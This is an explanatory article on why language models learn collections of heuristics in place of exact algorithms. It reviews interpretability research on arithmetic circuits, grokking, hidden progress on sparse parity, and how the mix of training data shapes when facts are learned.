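# Why language models fail to learn the correct circuit on their own: undertraining, model size and grokking as explanations

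## What it means to learn the correct circuit

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text one piece at a time. In doing so, they learn many tasks that a short, exact procedure can solve, such as adding two numbers or chaining two facts. But when researchers look inside trained models, they often find a collection of partial rules that gives the right answer most of the time. No one yet knows why training stops there. The models may not have trained for long enough, may be too small, or may switch to the exact procedure only later in training. Training may also be stuck, or the partial rules may suit this kind of network better.

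Column addition solves 36 + 59 by starting on the right, where 6 + 9 is 15. That gives a 5 and a carried 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, so the answer is 95. Repeating the same step adds numbers of any length. Another method uses overlapping rules. A number close to 36 plus a number close to 59 is between 90 and 100, and a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Only 95 satisfies both rules, so this method gets the right answer without carrying.

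The two rules fail on 34 + 55. Both numbers are close enough to 36 and 59 for the range rule to apply, and the last digit has to be 9, so the rules together give 99 instead of 89. A finer range rule would fix this case. Because there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, enough patches like this could in principle cover them all, but none of those patches would help with 4,836 + 2,759.

A partial rule like these is a *heuristic*. It makes the right answer more likely on some inputs and fails, or does nothing, on others. A *bag of heuristics* is a large number of independent heuristics whose contributions add up to the model's answer. The phrase comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which traced the arithmetic of several language models to neurons that behave roughly this way.

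### What training does to a model

A model's behaviour depends on its *parameters* (or weights), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, or numbers. In Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. So the model receives 36 as one symbol rather than as a 3 and a 6, and has to learn from the text which digits the symbol stands for before it can do anything like column addition.

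At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The lower the probability it gave the token that actually followed, the higher the *loss*. In each training step, *gradient descent* calculates which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss on the current batch of text, then moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. Researchers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during training and can compare them later to see when an ability appeared.

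The training loss depends only on the model's predictions, so column addition and a bag of heuristics have the same loss if they give the same probabilities on the training text, however differently they behave on other inputs. Training also proceeds in small steps, so it mostly reaches solutions through intermediate stages that each lower the loss. An incomplete set of heuristics already answers some sums correctly, but a partly learned carrying procedure may not improve the predictions at all.

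The language models at issue here are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token position has a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write a layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

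where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has added its output. *Attention heads* mainly move information between positions, for instance from "36" and "59" to the equals sign. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of *neurons*. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to that number. Because all these contributions add, a hundred neurons that each raise the logit of "95" a little can produce 95 between them, without any one of them carrying out an addition.

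### How researchers find a circuit

A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components (attention heads, neurons, whole MLPs) that together carry out one task. The standard way to find one is *activation patching*. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, ran a model on the prompt "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, and on "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They then ran the first prompt again, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second. If this lowers the probability of 158 or raises that of 38, the component carries something the answer depends on. They repeated this for each attention head and MLP at each position, averaged the results over many prompts, and kept the components with large effects.

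The next job is to check that the chosen components are enough. *Ablation* means switching a component off to see what the model loses. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over all arithmetic prompts, which removes whatever it contributed about this particular sum. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the model's performance survives:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

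Here $NL$ is the logit of the right answer divided by the largest logit, $c$ stands for the circuit alone, $M$ for the intact model, and $\emptyset$ for the model with every component averaged out. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. For arithmetic in Llama 3 8B they obtained 0.96. This is high compared with the typical circuit, which Barez and colleagues say explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ.

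Faithfulness measures whether researchers have found the parts that produce the model's answers, so a bag of heuristics can score as high as column addition would. Nikankin and colleagues also used only prompts that the model completed correctly. This is sensible for locating a circuit, but it means that the 0.96 applies only to sums the model gets right.

A third tool, the *linear probe*, is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact off a model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes for each layer and position, and could recover the answer to a sum accurately only at the final position and from layer 16 onwards, which suggests where the model produces it. A probe shows that information is present, but it takes an intervention such as patching to show that later layers use it. Other methods trace circuits in a stand-in for the model. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen,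 Lindsey and colleagues, replaces the MLPs with more readable components that approximate them, so the circuits it finds are only as accurate as the approximation.

### Three tests of "correct"

People who say that a model "has learned addition" can mean that it answers familiar sums correctly, that it answers sums it has not seen before (including longer ones), or that its internal mechanism matches an algorithm for addition. A model can meet some of these criteria without meeting all of them. Here, *correct circuit* refers to the third meaning, a mechanism that implements an algorithm that gives the right answer on every valid input of the task.

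A model can do well on inputs it was trained on and fail on new ones because it can memorise the answers to the former. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun et al., 2023) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell whether the first three digits of a random string of thirty 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were noise. The network soon did well on its 1,200 training strings but still did no better than chance on new ones. Its weights showed that it was using all thirty digits, including the noise, to tell the training strings apart. Language models see far more varied data, so they rarely rely on memorisation alone. But a heuristic that works in common cases produces a milder form of the same gap, because the inputs on which it fails are rare in the training text and add little to the loss.

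High accuracy on new inputs doesn't prove that a model has learned the intended circuit. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two-hop questions, which require joining two stored facts through an unstated middle term (to give the birth year of Barack's wife, a model must first identify Michelle). Their models were trained on 40,000 invented facts individually, but the two-hop questions in training left out 5% of those facts, and the test questions combined the omitted ones. In one variant, the researchers added training questions that used these facts in the second step only. The model eventually scored well on unseen combinations, but the middle term no longer appeared in its intermediate layers. The researchers call this "fake grokking". Reading a layer's contents is weaker evidence than intervening on it, so the middle term could have been there in a form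 their method missed. Their interpretation is more convincing because, when they taught this model new facts, it memorised them but could not combine them with the old ones. Models with the intended circuit did better, though only when the new fact came in the first step.

The test of mechanism also has problems. A correct algorithm need not be the one taught in school. Pearce and colleagues describe a network that adds numbers on a clock face using waves of several frequencies, which is an algorithm rather than a heuristic. Whether a circuit counts as correct also depends on which inputs are valid. A complete table of answers is a correct algorithm for one-digit sums, but it can't cover sums of arbitrary length. Finally, the behaviour that a circuit leaves unexplained may be the part that matters. Barez and colleagues point out that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases, which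 is where an algorithm and a good set of heuristics differ.

### Five explanations and where they overlap

The *undertraining* explanation is that the same model would learn the correct circuit with more training steps or more examples of the task. More examples can come from training longer on the same mixture of text or from raising the *task density*, the share of the training data that carries information about the task. The *model size* explanation is that more training would not be enough and the model needs more parameters.

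Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give a way to draw the line between these two. They start from the usual empirical formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training data:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to experiments. Unlimited data removes the last term but does not change the middle one. A small model may have a higher loss than a large model that has trained on a sensible, finite amount of data. If unlimited data would bring the small model's loss below the large model's, the small model was merely undertrained. If its loss would still be higher, the gap is due to size.

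This definition uses loss averaged over all text, and a single task such as addition may account for only a tiny part of it. Huang and colleagues also concede that the formula may not hold in the limit. Still, the definition makes clear what each side is claiming. It also allows "too small" to mean two different things. A model might be unable to hold the algorithm at all, or it might have room for the algorithm but use its neurons for simpler and more common tasks. Huang and colleagues argue for the second explanation, crowding out, because the small models in their synthetic experiments could learn every task on its own but failed on the rare and complex ones when trained on the mixture.

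*Grokking* is generalisation that arrives long after a model has fitted its training examples. In the standard picture, the model first has a *memorising circuit*, which works only on the training examples, and later a *generalising circuit*, which also works on unseen ones. As an explanation for a missing circuit, grokking implies that the model has yet to make this switch, and that it would do so if training continued past the point of fit with *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Applying this explanation to language models takes some care. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) notes that pretraining repeats little data and has no explicit division into training and validation examples, so it is not obvious what would count as the point of fit.

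Undertraining and grokking can both explain the same failure. Undertraining means that the model needs more training, while grokking describes how the change happens once the model gets it. In the basic version of the two-hop experiment, He and colleagues saw the model fit its training questions after about 100,000 steps, but its answers to the held-out combinations settled only after a million. At 200,000 steps, the model was therefore undertrained and had not yet grokked. When the researchers instead supplied combined questions with the held-out facts in both positions, the same kind of circuit was in place within 300,000 steps, so more examples of the task reduced the training needed. (These models reuse the same weights in every layer, which ordinary language models don't, so the figures may not carry over.) Grokking implies that accuracy on new inputs hardly moves for a long stretch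 and then rises, whereas plain undertraining is compatible with steady improvement and doesn't particularly depend on weight decay.

Model size is hard to separate from undertraining and grokking. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers of many widths on division in clock arithmetic. The smallest learned neither the training examples nor the test examples. Somewhat larger ones generalised with no delay, and larger ones still memorised first and generalised later. So extra parameters can make the correct circuit possible, but can also lead the model to memorise first. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) treats the delay as a sign that the training data carry too little information for the model's architecture, which makes grokking partly a matter of data and size. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics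 Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found one threshold in task density and another in model size for the same kind of task, so a failure to learn it doesn't by itself show whether the task density or the model size was too low.

According to the two rival explanations, more training or a larger model would not solve the problem. One is that training is stuck in a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change of the weights improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. The correct circuit would then have a lower loss, and the model could hold it, but gradient descent has no downhill path to it from the heuristics. A different route would help, for instance an extra training signal that rewards the intermediate steps. The other explanation is that the heuristics suit the network better. Because of how a transformer adds up many small contributions, and which inputs are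 common in its training text, the bag of heuristics would reach a low loss with fewer weights and neurons, and the correct circuit would improve the loss too little to justify the extra ones it needs. The remedy would then be to change the architecture, or to change the data so that the heuristics no longer achieve a low loss.

The competing explanations predict opposite results when someone builds the correct circuit into a model by hand and then continues ordinary training. If training was merely stuck, the model should keep the circuit. If the heuristics suit the network better, they should gradually return.

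## How pretrained models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is the best-studied case of a model that uses partial rules where an exact procedure exists. Nikankin and colleagues examined four models: Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with six to seven billion parameters each. They gave the models no extra training on sums, because they wanted to see what ordinary pretraining produces. The prompts were bare sums such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300 and an answer that fits into a single token. The models answered these shares correctly:

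| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

(Division here means the whole-number part of the result. Half of the permitted division prompts have the answer 0, which inflates the scores of the two weaker models.)

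The Llama models are good at adding small numbers, but a model with a correct circuit for addition would not get 3% of these sums wrong. Llama3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama3-8B and adds no better, although it multiplies much better.

### From "226 − 68" to 158

Activation patching gave roughly the same results in all four models. In Llama3-8B, the first MLP processes each number separately and adds numerical properties to its token. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads then copy this information to the final position, the equals sign. One head copies the first number, a second copies the operator and a third copies the second number. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20.

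The MLPs at the final position produce the answer, from layer 16 onwards. To see which sums strongly activate each important neuron in these MLPs, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. To see which answers the neuron's fixed pattern favours, they used the *logit lens*, which converts a vector from the middle of the model directly into scores for the vocabulary, as if it were the final output.

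Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68" it therefore raises the logit of 158, but also those of 157, 163 and all the others. If a second neuron raises answers ending in 8 and a third raises answers with a 5 in the tens place, 158 is the only number in the range that all three raise. It can then have the highest logit even though none of the neurons computes the subtraction.

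Neurons like these, which directly make particular answers more likely, are *direct heuristics*. *Indirect heuristics* respond to only one of the two numbers (for instance, when the first is even) and mostly add information that later neurons can use.

A small number of neurons performs most of the computation. When the researchers kept the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the others with their averages, the circuit still had high faithfulness. The four operations share some of these neurons, but about 45% of those important for each operation are specific to it.

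### Testing the bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues drew up a list of heuristic types and automatically checked every important neuron against it, to avoid concluding too much from a few neurons with neat patterns. A neuron can respond to a range of values, to a remainder (numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5), to a digit pattern (a 6 in the tens place), or to two identical numbers. For division, it can also favour a small set of unrelated results. To test whether a neuron matches a rule that applies to $k$ problems, they take the $k$ problems on which the neuron is most active, or for direct heuristics the $k$ on which it most favours the right answer, and count how many the rule covers. An overlap of at least 60% counts as a match. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic.

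That number depends on the 60% threshold, which the researchers set by hand, and on the list of rules. The list contains many ranges and remainders, so a neuron has many chances to match one. A neuron that matches a rule on 60% of its sums is also a fairly unreliable version of that rule. The ablation experiments are better evidence because they test whether the labels predict what the model loses when neurons are disabled.

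In the first experiment, the researchers switched off all neurons of one heuristic type at a time. They then tested the model on 100 sums to which the heuristic applied and 100 to which it did not, all of which the intact model answered correctly. Accuracy on the first group fell by 29% on average, from a starting level of 95%, and by less on the second group. It did not fall further because some heuristics fail to activate on sums they should cover, and because several other heuristics support each sum. In the second experiment, the researchers used the two numbers and the answer to list the heuristics that should apply to each sum, then switched off the best-matching neurons. This hurt the model far more than switching off equally many neurons from heuristics that did not apply, which shows that the researchers could identify neurons the model needed for a sum from the sum alone.

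A bag of heuristics could get a sum wrong because no heuristic covers it or because the relevant heuristics are too weak. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong, but their combined contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. The difference and the sample were both small, but the result is some evidence against the idea that the model fails only because it is missing a few heuristics.

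The later study *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) supports the same conclusion with more data. It tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as plain arithmetic, Python code and word problems, and found a core of neurons that matters in all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none.

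This is less surprising than it sounds, because the activations in the successful run already carry the answer from the middle layers on, and copying them may just transfer that answer. The copying shows that the shared neurons are enough to produce the right answer when their activations are right, but it doesn't explain why those activations were wrong in the failed run. I put more weight on the accuracies. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, solved 21% of multiplications written as bare sums and 73% of the same multiplications written as code. Its size and training were the same in both cases, so neither can fully explain its failures on bare sums.

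### Waves and clocks

Other researchers have found more order in how models add. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. It reached 99.7% accuracy on pairs it had not seen. They then looked at which answers each layer favoured for "Put together 15 and 93". Some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108, the correct answer. Others raised the scores of every second, fifth or tenth number, always including 108.

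Waves describe both kinds. For a wave with period $T$ that peaks at the right answer, the contribution to the logit of a number $n$ is proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi (n-108)}{T}\right)$$

A wave with a period of 520 is almost flat around its peak, so 107 gets 99.99% of the support that 108 gets. This wave can rule out 300 but not 107. A wave with a period of 2 can rule out 107, where it is at its lowest, but not 106, where it peaks again. The sum of a few such waves has a single highest point, and in this example the five largest were enough to pick out 108.

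Zhou and colleagues checked this by filtering waves out of the model. When they removed the long waves from the MLPs, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 while still getting the last digit right. When they removed the short waves from the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6. Removing long waves from attention or short waves from the MLPs left accuracy at 98% or above.

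Their most useful evidence on why training fails came from a much smaller model, GPT-2-small. Trained on the same sums from random weights, it levelled off at 54% accuracy. When the researchers gave it the number tokens' starting vectors from a pretrained model, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. The pretrained vectors already contain waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. So the model was large enough and had enough examples to learn to add numbers in this range, but it did not learn to do so from random weights. A much longer run might have succeeded, since the researchers stopped once accuracy had converged.

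Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went further and proposed a complete algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number $a$ as a point on a *helix*:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots\right]^{\top}$$

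The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ places the resulting nine values in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a clock face with $T$ hours. To add $b$ to $a$, the model starts with the hand at $a$ and turns it by the angle for $b$. For 36 + 59, the hand on the ten-hour clock moves from 6 to 5, and the hand on the hundred-hour clock ends at 95. For 68 + 59, the hundred-hour clock shows 27, so the linear term $a$ has to supply the missing hundred. Researchers first found this "Clock" algorithm in small networks trained on modular addition.

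To test the helix, they replaced the model's actual representation of a number with the fitted one. The fitted helix raised the logit of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 6.1 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions, each measured at its best layer. They also identified what different layers do in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

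Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$. They suspect that the model uses identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but did not find that computation in the weights. The helix for $a+b$ also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they accept that the Clock may be one of several methods.

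The third account is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a reviewer's summary, the study found "lookup table" components for addition. One is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Naganna and colleagues describe the circuit as two pathways, one for coarse and one for fine numerical detail. Their description is close to the method of overlapping rules for 36 + 59.

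### One mechanism or several

These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. If a neuron's activation rises and falls with a period of 10 as the sum increases, and peaks at sums ending in 5, Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of a clock, while Nikankin and colleagues would call it a digit-pattern heuristic. The range heuristics correspond to the long waves and to the linear part of the helix. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that around 1% of the neurons perform most of the arithmetic computation. On bare sums, the labels that Naganna and colleagues gave to the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B included 808 for digit patterns in the result, 596 for its remainders and 387 for its ranges, as one would expect if many of those neurons followed short waves.

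Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier features part of a more complex mechanism, and some of the neurons they found fall outside those features. For example, one neuron in layer 29 of Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8, a pattern that corresponds to none of the four clocks.

The main disagreement is about whether the model computes a shared intermediate result. In the Clock account, the middle layers compute one representation of $a+b$ and all the later neurons work from it, whereas in a bag of independent heuristics each neuron recognises its own feature of the sum without a shared representation. The patching results for the helix of $a+b$ favour the Clock, at least in GPT-J. But no one has found the step that produces the helix, so separate rules, each contributing one aspect of the sum, could also have built it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning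 in LLMs* (2026) still treats a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

The two explanations imply different failures. If models use something like the Clock, training has already found an algorithm, but it runs imprecisely. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums in the Clock experiments right, so its algorithm, if it is the Clock, fails on about a fifth of sums of two numbers below 100. More training or more neurons could plausibly reduce that imprecision. If models use independent rules, there is no algorithm to make more precise, and improving the rules would still leave a collection of separate rules. The two groups may also have seen somewhat different behaviour. GPT-J's 80.5% came from prompts with added instructions and smaller numbers, while it got 23% of the bare sums right.

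### Carrying only one digit ahead

In all of this work, the answers fit into one token. This makes the models easier to study but removes the hardest part of addition, which is passing a carry from digit to digit. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied two such models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, together with Llama-3-8B. A model that produces digits one at a time has to start with the leftmost, which may depend on a carry from far to the right. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer is 4 only because 7 + 5 carries into the tens, and the tens then carry into the hundreds. According to the researchers, the models look just one digit ahead. If $t$ is the sum of the digits one place to the right, the estimated carry for two numbers is one of

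$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t+1}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The two values are the same unless $t$ is exactly 9, as it is for the 4 and the 5 here. In that case the rule has to guess.

Several results support this. Linear probes on Mistral and Gemma could not reliably recover the last digit of the answer while the models were producing the first. On specially chosen sums, both models did well when one digit of lookahead was enough and struggled when the middle digits added up to 9, whether or not there was a carry. Llama-3-8B, which produces three digits per token, had the same problem when six-digit numbers forced it to split the answer across tokens. It handled 111,721 + 111,435, where the carry into the thousands starts one place to the right, but its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on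 sums like 111,382 + 111,634, where the carry starts two places away.

The rule matches the models' overall accuracy less exactly than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They calculate that it gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1% and Mistral's 94.6%. But this assumes that all 19 possible values of $t$ are equally likely, when 9 is the most common, produced by 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. With random digits the rule should be right about 95% of the time, so Gemma does a little better than the rule predicts. With four numbers the carry can be as high as 3, so the rule gives only a guess whenever $t$ ends in 7, 8 or 9, and its accuracy falls to 88% by their calculation or about 85% with random digits. The models' accuracy does fall roughly along the predicted curve as the number of terms grows.

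The lookahead rule also suggests why training might stop where it does. With no lookahead, a model guesses the carry wrong about half the time. One digit of lookahead cuts the errors to about 5%, and a second would cut them to about 0.5%, because the model would then have to guess only when two neighbouring digit pairs both add up to 9. Each further digit removes a tenth as many errors as the previous one, so training puts correspondingly little pressure on the model to learn it. This would explain slow progress, but it doesn't prove that progress stops. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

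### What happens during training

If the bag of heuristics is only a stage, a model's checkpoints might show signs of the next one. Nikankin and colleagues analysed public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Step 23,000 was the earliest at which they considered the model's arithmetic good enough to study.

They first traced the final model's neurons back through earlier checkpoints. Some already implemented the same heuristic at the first checkpoint, and the share that did rose steadily after that, with no sudden change. The intermediate checkpoints also had heuristic neurons that later dropped out of the circuit, but these contributed less. The neurons that remained in the final circuit accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each checkpoint.

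Next, they looked for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics might have replaced. At each checkpoint, they took 50 correctly answered problems per operation and switched off the heuristic neurons that applied to each. Switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so no other mechanism was producing many of those answers. The researchers suggest that models settle on simple strategies early and then reinforce them. They leave open whether regularisation, such as weight decay, would change that.

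This is good evidence about how the heuristics form, but Pythia-6.9B is a poor model for deciding whether they are permanent. The final model answers 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly, so the analysis follows the minority of problems it gets right. The analysis does not cover the first 23,000 steps, when arithmetic ability first appeared. Switching off neurons and measuring accuracy would also miss an exact circuit that had begun to form but was still too weak to affect the answers.

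The main limitation is that the evidence ends at step 143,000, when training stopped. The gradual build-up of heuristics until then is equally consistent with a model that would have kept refining them indefinitely and one that would have replaced them later. The newer work by Naganna and colleagues does not resolve this, because they studied only finished models, all from the Llama 3 family that Meta released in 2024.

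## The case for undertraining

The simplest explanation for why Pythia-6.9B lacks the exact algorithm is that its training ended too early, at step 143,000. On this account, models learn heuristics first because each one lowers the loss on its own, and researchers keep finding heuristics because they study models whose training stopped before the exact circuit had formed.

If the model is undertrained because it took too few steps overall, the same training should continue, but if the training text contains too few sums, adding more of them would help more than training for longer.

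A model can have a low overall loss and still be undertrained on a rare task. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that gets 97% of those sums right, as Llama3-8B does on short additions, would get a sum wrong about once every three million tokens. An exact algorithm would remove those errors, but the improvement would be far too small to see in the overall loss, and nearly all of the gradient would come from other text.

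### Progress that the loss doesn't show

The best evidence that a network can be on its way to an algorithm without any visible sign comes from a task called *sparse parity*. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, gave networks random strings of $n$ digits, each either +1 or −1. The right answer is the product of $k$ particular digits, and the network has to work out which ones:

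$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

With 50 digits, of which three matter, there are 19,600 possible sets $S$. (Pearce and colleagues' task with thirty digits was of this kind.)

In sparse parity, a partly correct solution is no more accurate than guessing. If the answer is $x_1x_2x_3$, a network that has found $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not $x_3$ gets half the strings wrong, because $x_3$ flips the answer half the time. The product over any wrong set of digits has zero correlation with the right answer, even if the set is wrong in only one place.

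Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task, including small transformers. They used fresh random strings at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorise. In most cases the error stayed at chance level for a long time and then dropped quickly to zero. Despite this sudden drop, the networks did not seem to be searching at random, because a random search is most likely to succeed right at the start and none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended much more on a network's initial weights than on which strings it saw.

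The mechanism is easiest to follow when only two digits matter, so that the answer is $y = x_1x_2$. A neuron that starts with equal weights on all digits is active whenever the string has more +1s than −1s. The gradient for the weight on digit $i$ depends on how strongly $y \cdot x_i$ correlates with the neuron's activity. For the first digit, this product is $x_2$, and a single digit correlates slightly with the majority. For an irrelevant digit such as the third, the product is $x_1x_2x_3$, which correlates with the majority much less. The average gradient therefore pushes the two relevant weights slightly harder than the rest. In the cases covered by the proof, this difference is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so it shrinks as the strings get longer (larger $n$) and as more digits matter (larger $k$).

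While the difference between the weights is small, the irrelevant digits still outweigh the relevant ones and the network's answers are no better than chance. But the researchers found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily during this plateau, and that this measure distinguished networks that were learning the task from networks trained on random answers.

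For a simplified network, they also proved how long the plateau is. If $T(\epsilon)$ is the time at which the error first falls to $\epsilon$, then for $k \geq 3$

$$\frac{T(0.49)}{T(0)} \geq 1 - O\left(\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{1-k/2}\right)$$

On large parity problems, the network does no better than chance for nearly all of its training. Someone who stopped a run nine-tenths of the way through would conclude that the network can't learn parity, although it needed only a little more training.

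This is a strong argument against reading a flat curve as failure, but it only partly applies to arithmetic. For parity, the number of training steps grows roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, and faster than that on larger problems. Some tasks could therefore be learnable with more training, but only with more than anyone could run. Parity also has no heuristics that beat chance, so a model can't rely on them while the exact solution develops, whereas a bag of heuristics already answers most short sums. Showing that a particular model is making hidden progress also requires finding an internal signal that grows.

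### The plateau before factual recall

A similar plateau appears in language models on a task closer to ordinary text. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on short biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They wrote 25 sentence patterns for each attribute and, for each person, held back five of them for testing, so the model could not do well by memorising sentences.

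The loss first fell to the level a model can reach using only how common each birthplace is, without any information about who was born where. It plateaued there for a while before the model began to learn facts about individuals. When the researchers varied the population from 4,000 to 256,000 people, the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion.

To test what happens during the plateau, they saved checkpoints of one model and trained a second from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns (which positions each head reads from) with those of a checkpoint. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model, because at that stage the heads read mainly the words that indicate the type of fact and neglect the name. Until some heads connect the name to the answer,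 an error about a birthplace mostly changes how the model processes irrelevant words. So the part of the circuit that moves information formed while the model's recall was not improving.

The composition of the data made a large difference. In the default run, each person appeared in only about 32 biographies. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau became shorter, presumably because a model can learn where to look from a few familiar people and apply it to everyone. Too much imbalance led to overfitting. Starting with a small group of people and adding the rest later worked better still. Zucchet and colleagues report that the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on the model's size, which they varied up to 400 million parameters. This favours undertraining over model size as the explanation, at least for a model that trains on nothing but the task.

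### Thresholds in task density

Real training text mixes a rare task with much other material, which can affect whether a model learns the task. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and varied the biographies' share of the tokens. In one experiment, they trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, using biographies of 320,000 people. When the biographies made up 20% of the text or less, the model recalled 0.4% of the facts, the rate expected from guessing. At 30% it recalled 7%, and at 45% it recalled 58%.

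The natural objection is that the models with few biographies simply saw too few of them. One set of runs addresses this directly, because the total length of training made up for the lower share:

| Share of biographies | Training tokens | Biography tokens | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 billion | 12.8 billion | 87% |
| 40% | 32 billion | 12.8 billion | 40% |
| 20% | 64 billion | 12.8 billion | 0.5% |

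All three models were the same size, and each person appeared equally often in their training data. They differed in how much other text came between those appearances. The first run shows that the model was large enough to store most of the facts.

Gu and colleagues found that, at shares above 40%, halving the examples' share of the training data doubled the necessary training, as expected if a model just needs a certain number of examples. Below 40%, the necessary training grew much faster as the share fell. At a share of 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as predicted by even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares. They extended the run with a 20% share to 512 billion tokens, but the model still did no better than guessing after seeing each person about 3,000 times.

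Removing people from the training data helped a model learn biographies when more training had not. A 410-million-parameter model trained on data that was 20% biographies learned essentially nothing about the 1.28 million people in them. When the researchers removed half of the people but kept the share of biographies at 20%, each remaining person appeared twice as often, and the model recalled 37% of the facts about them.

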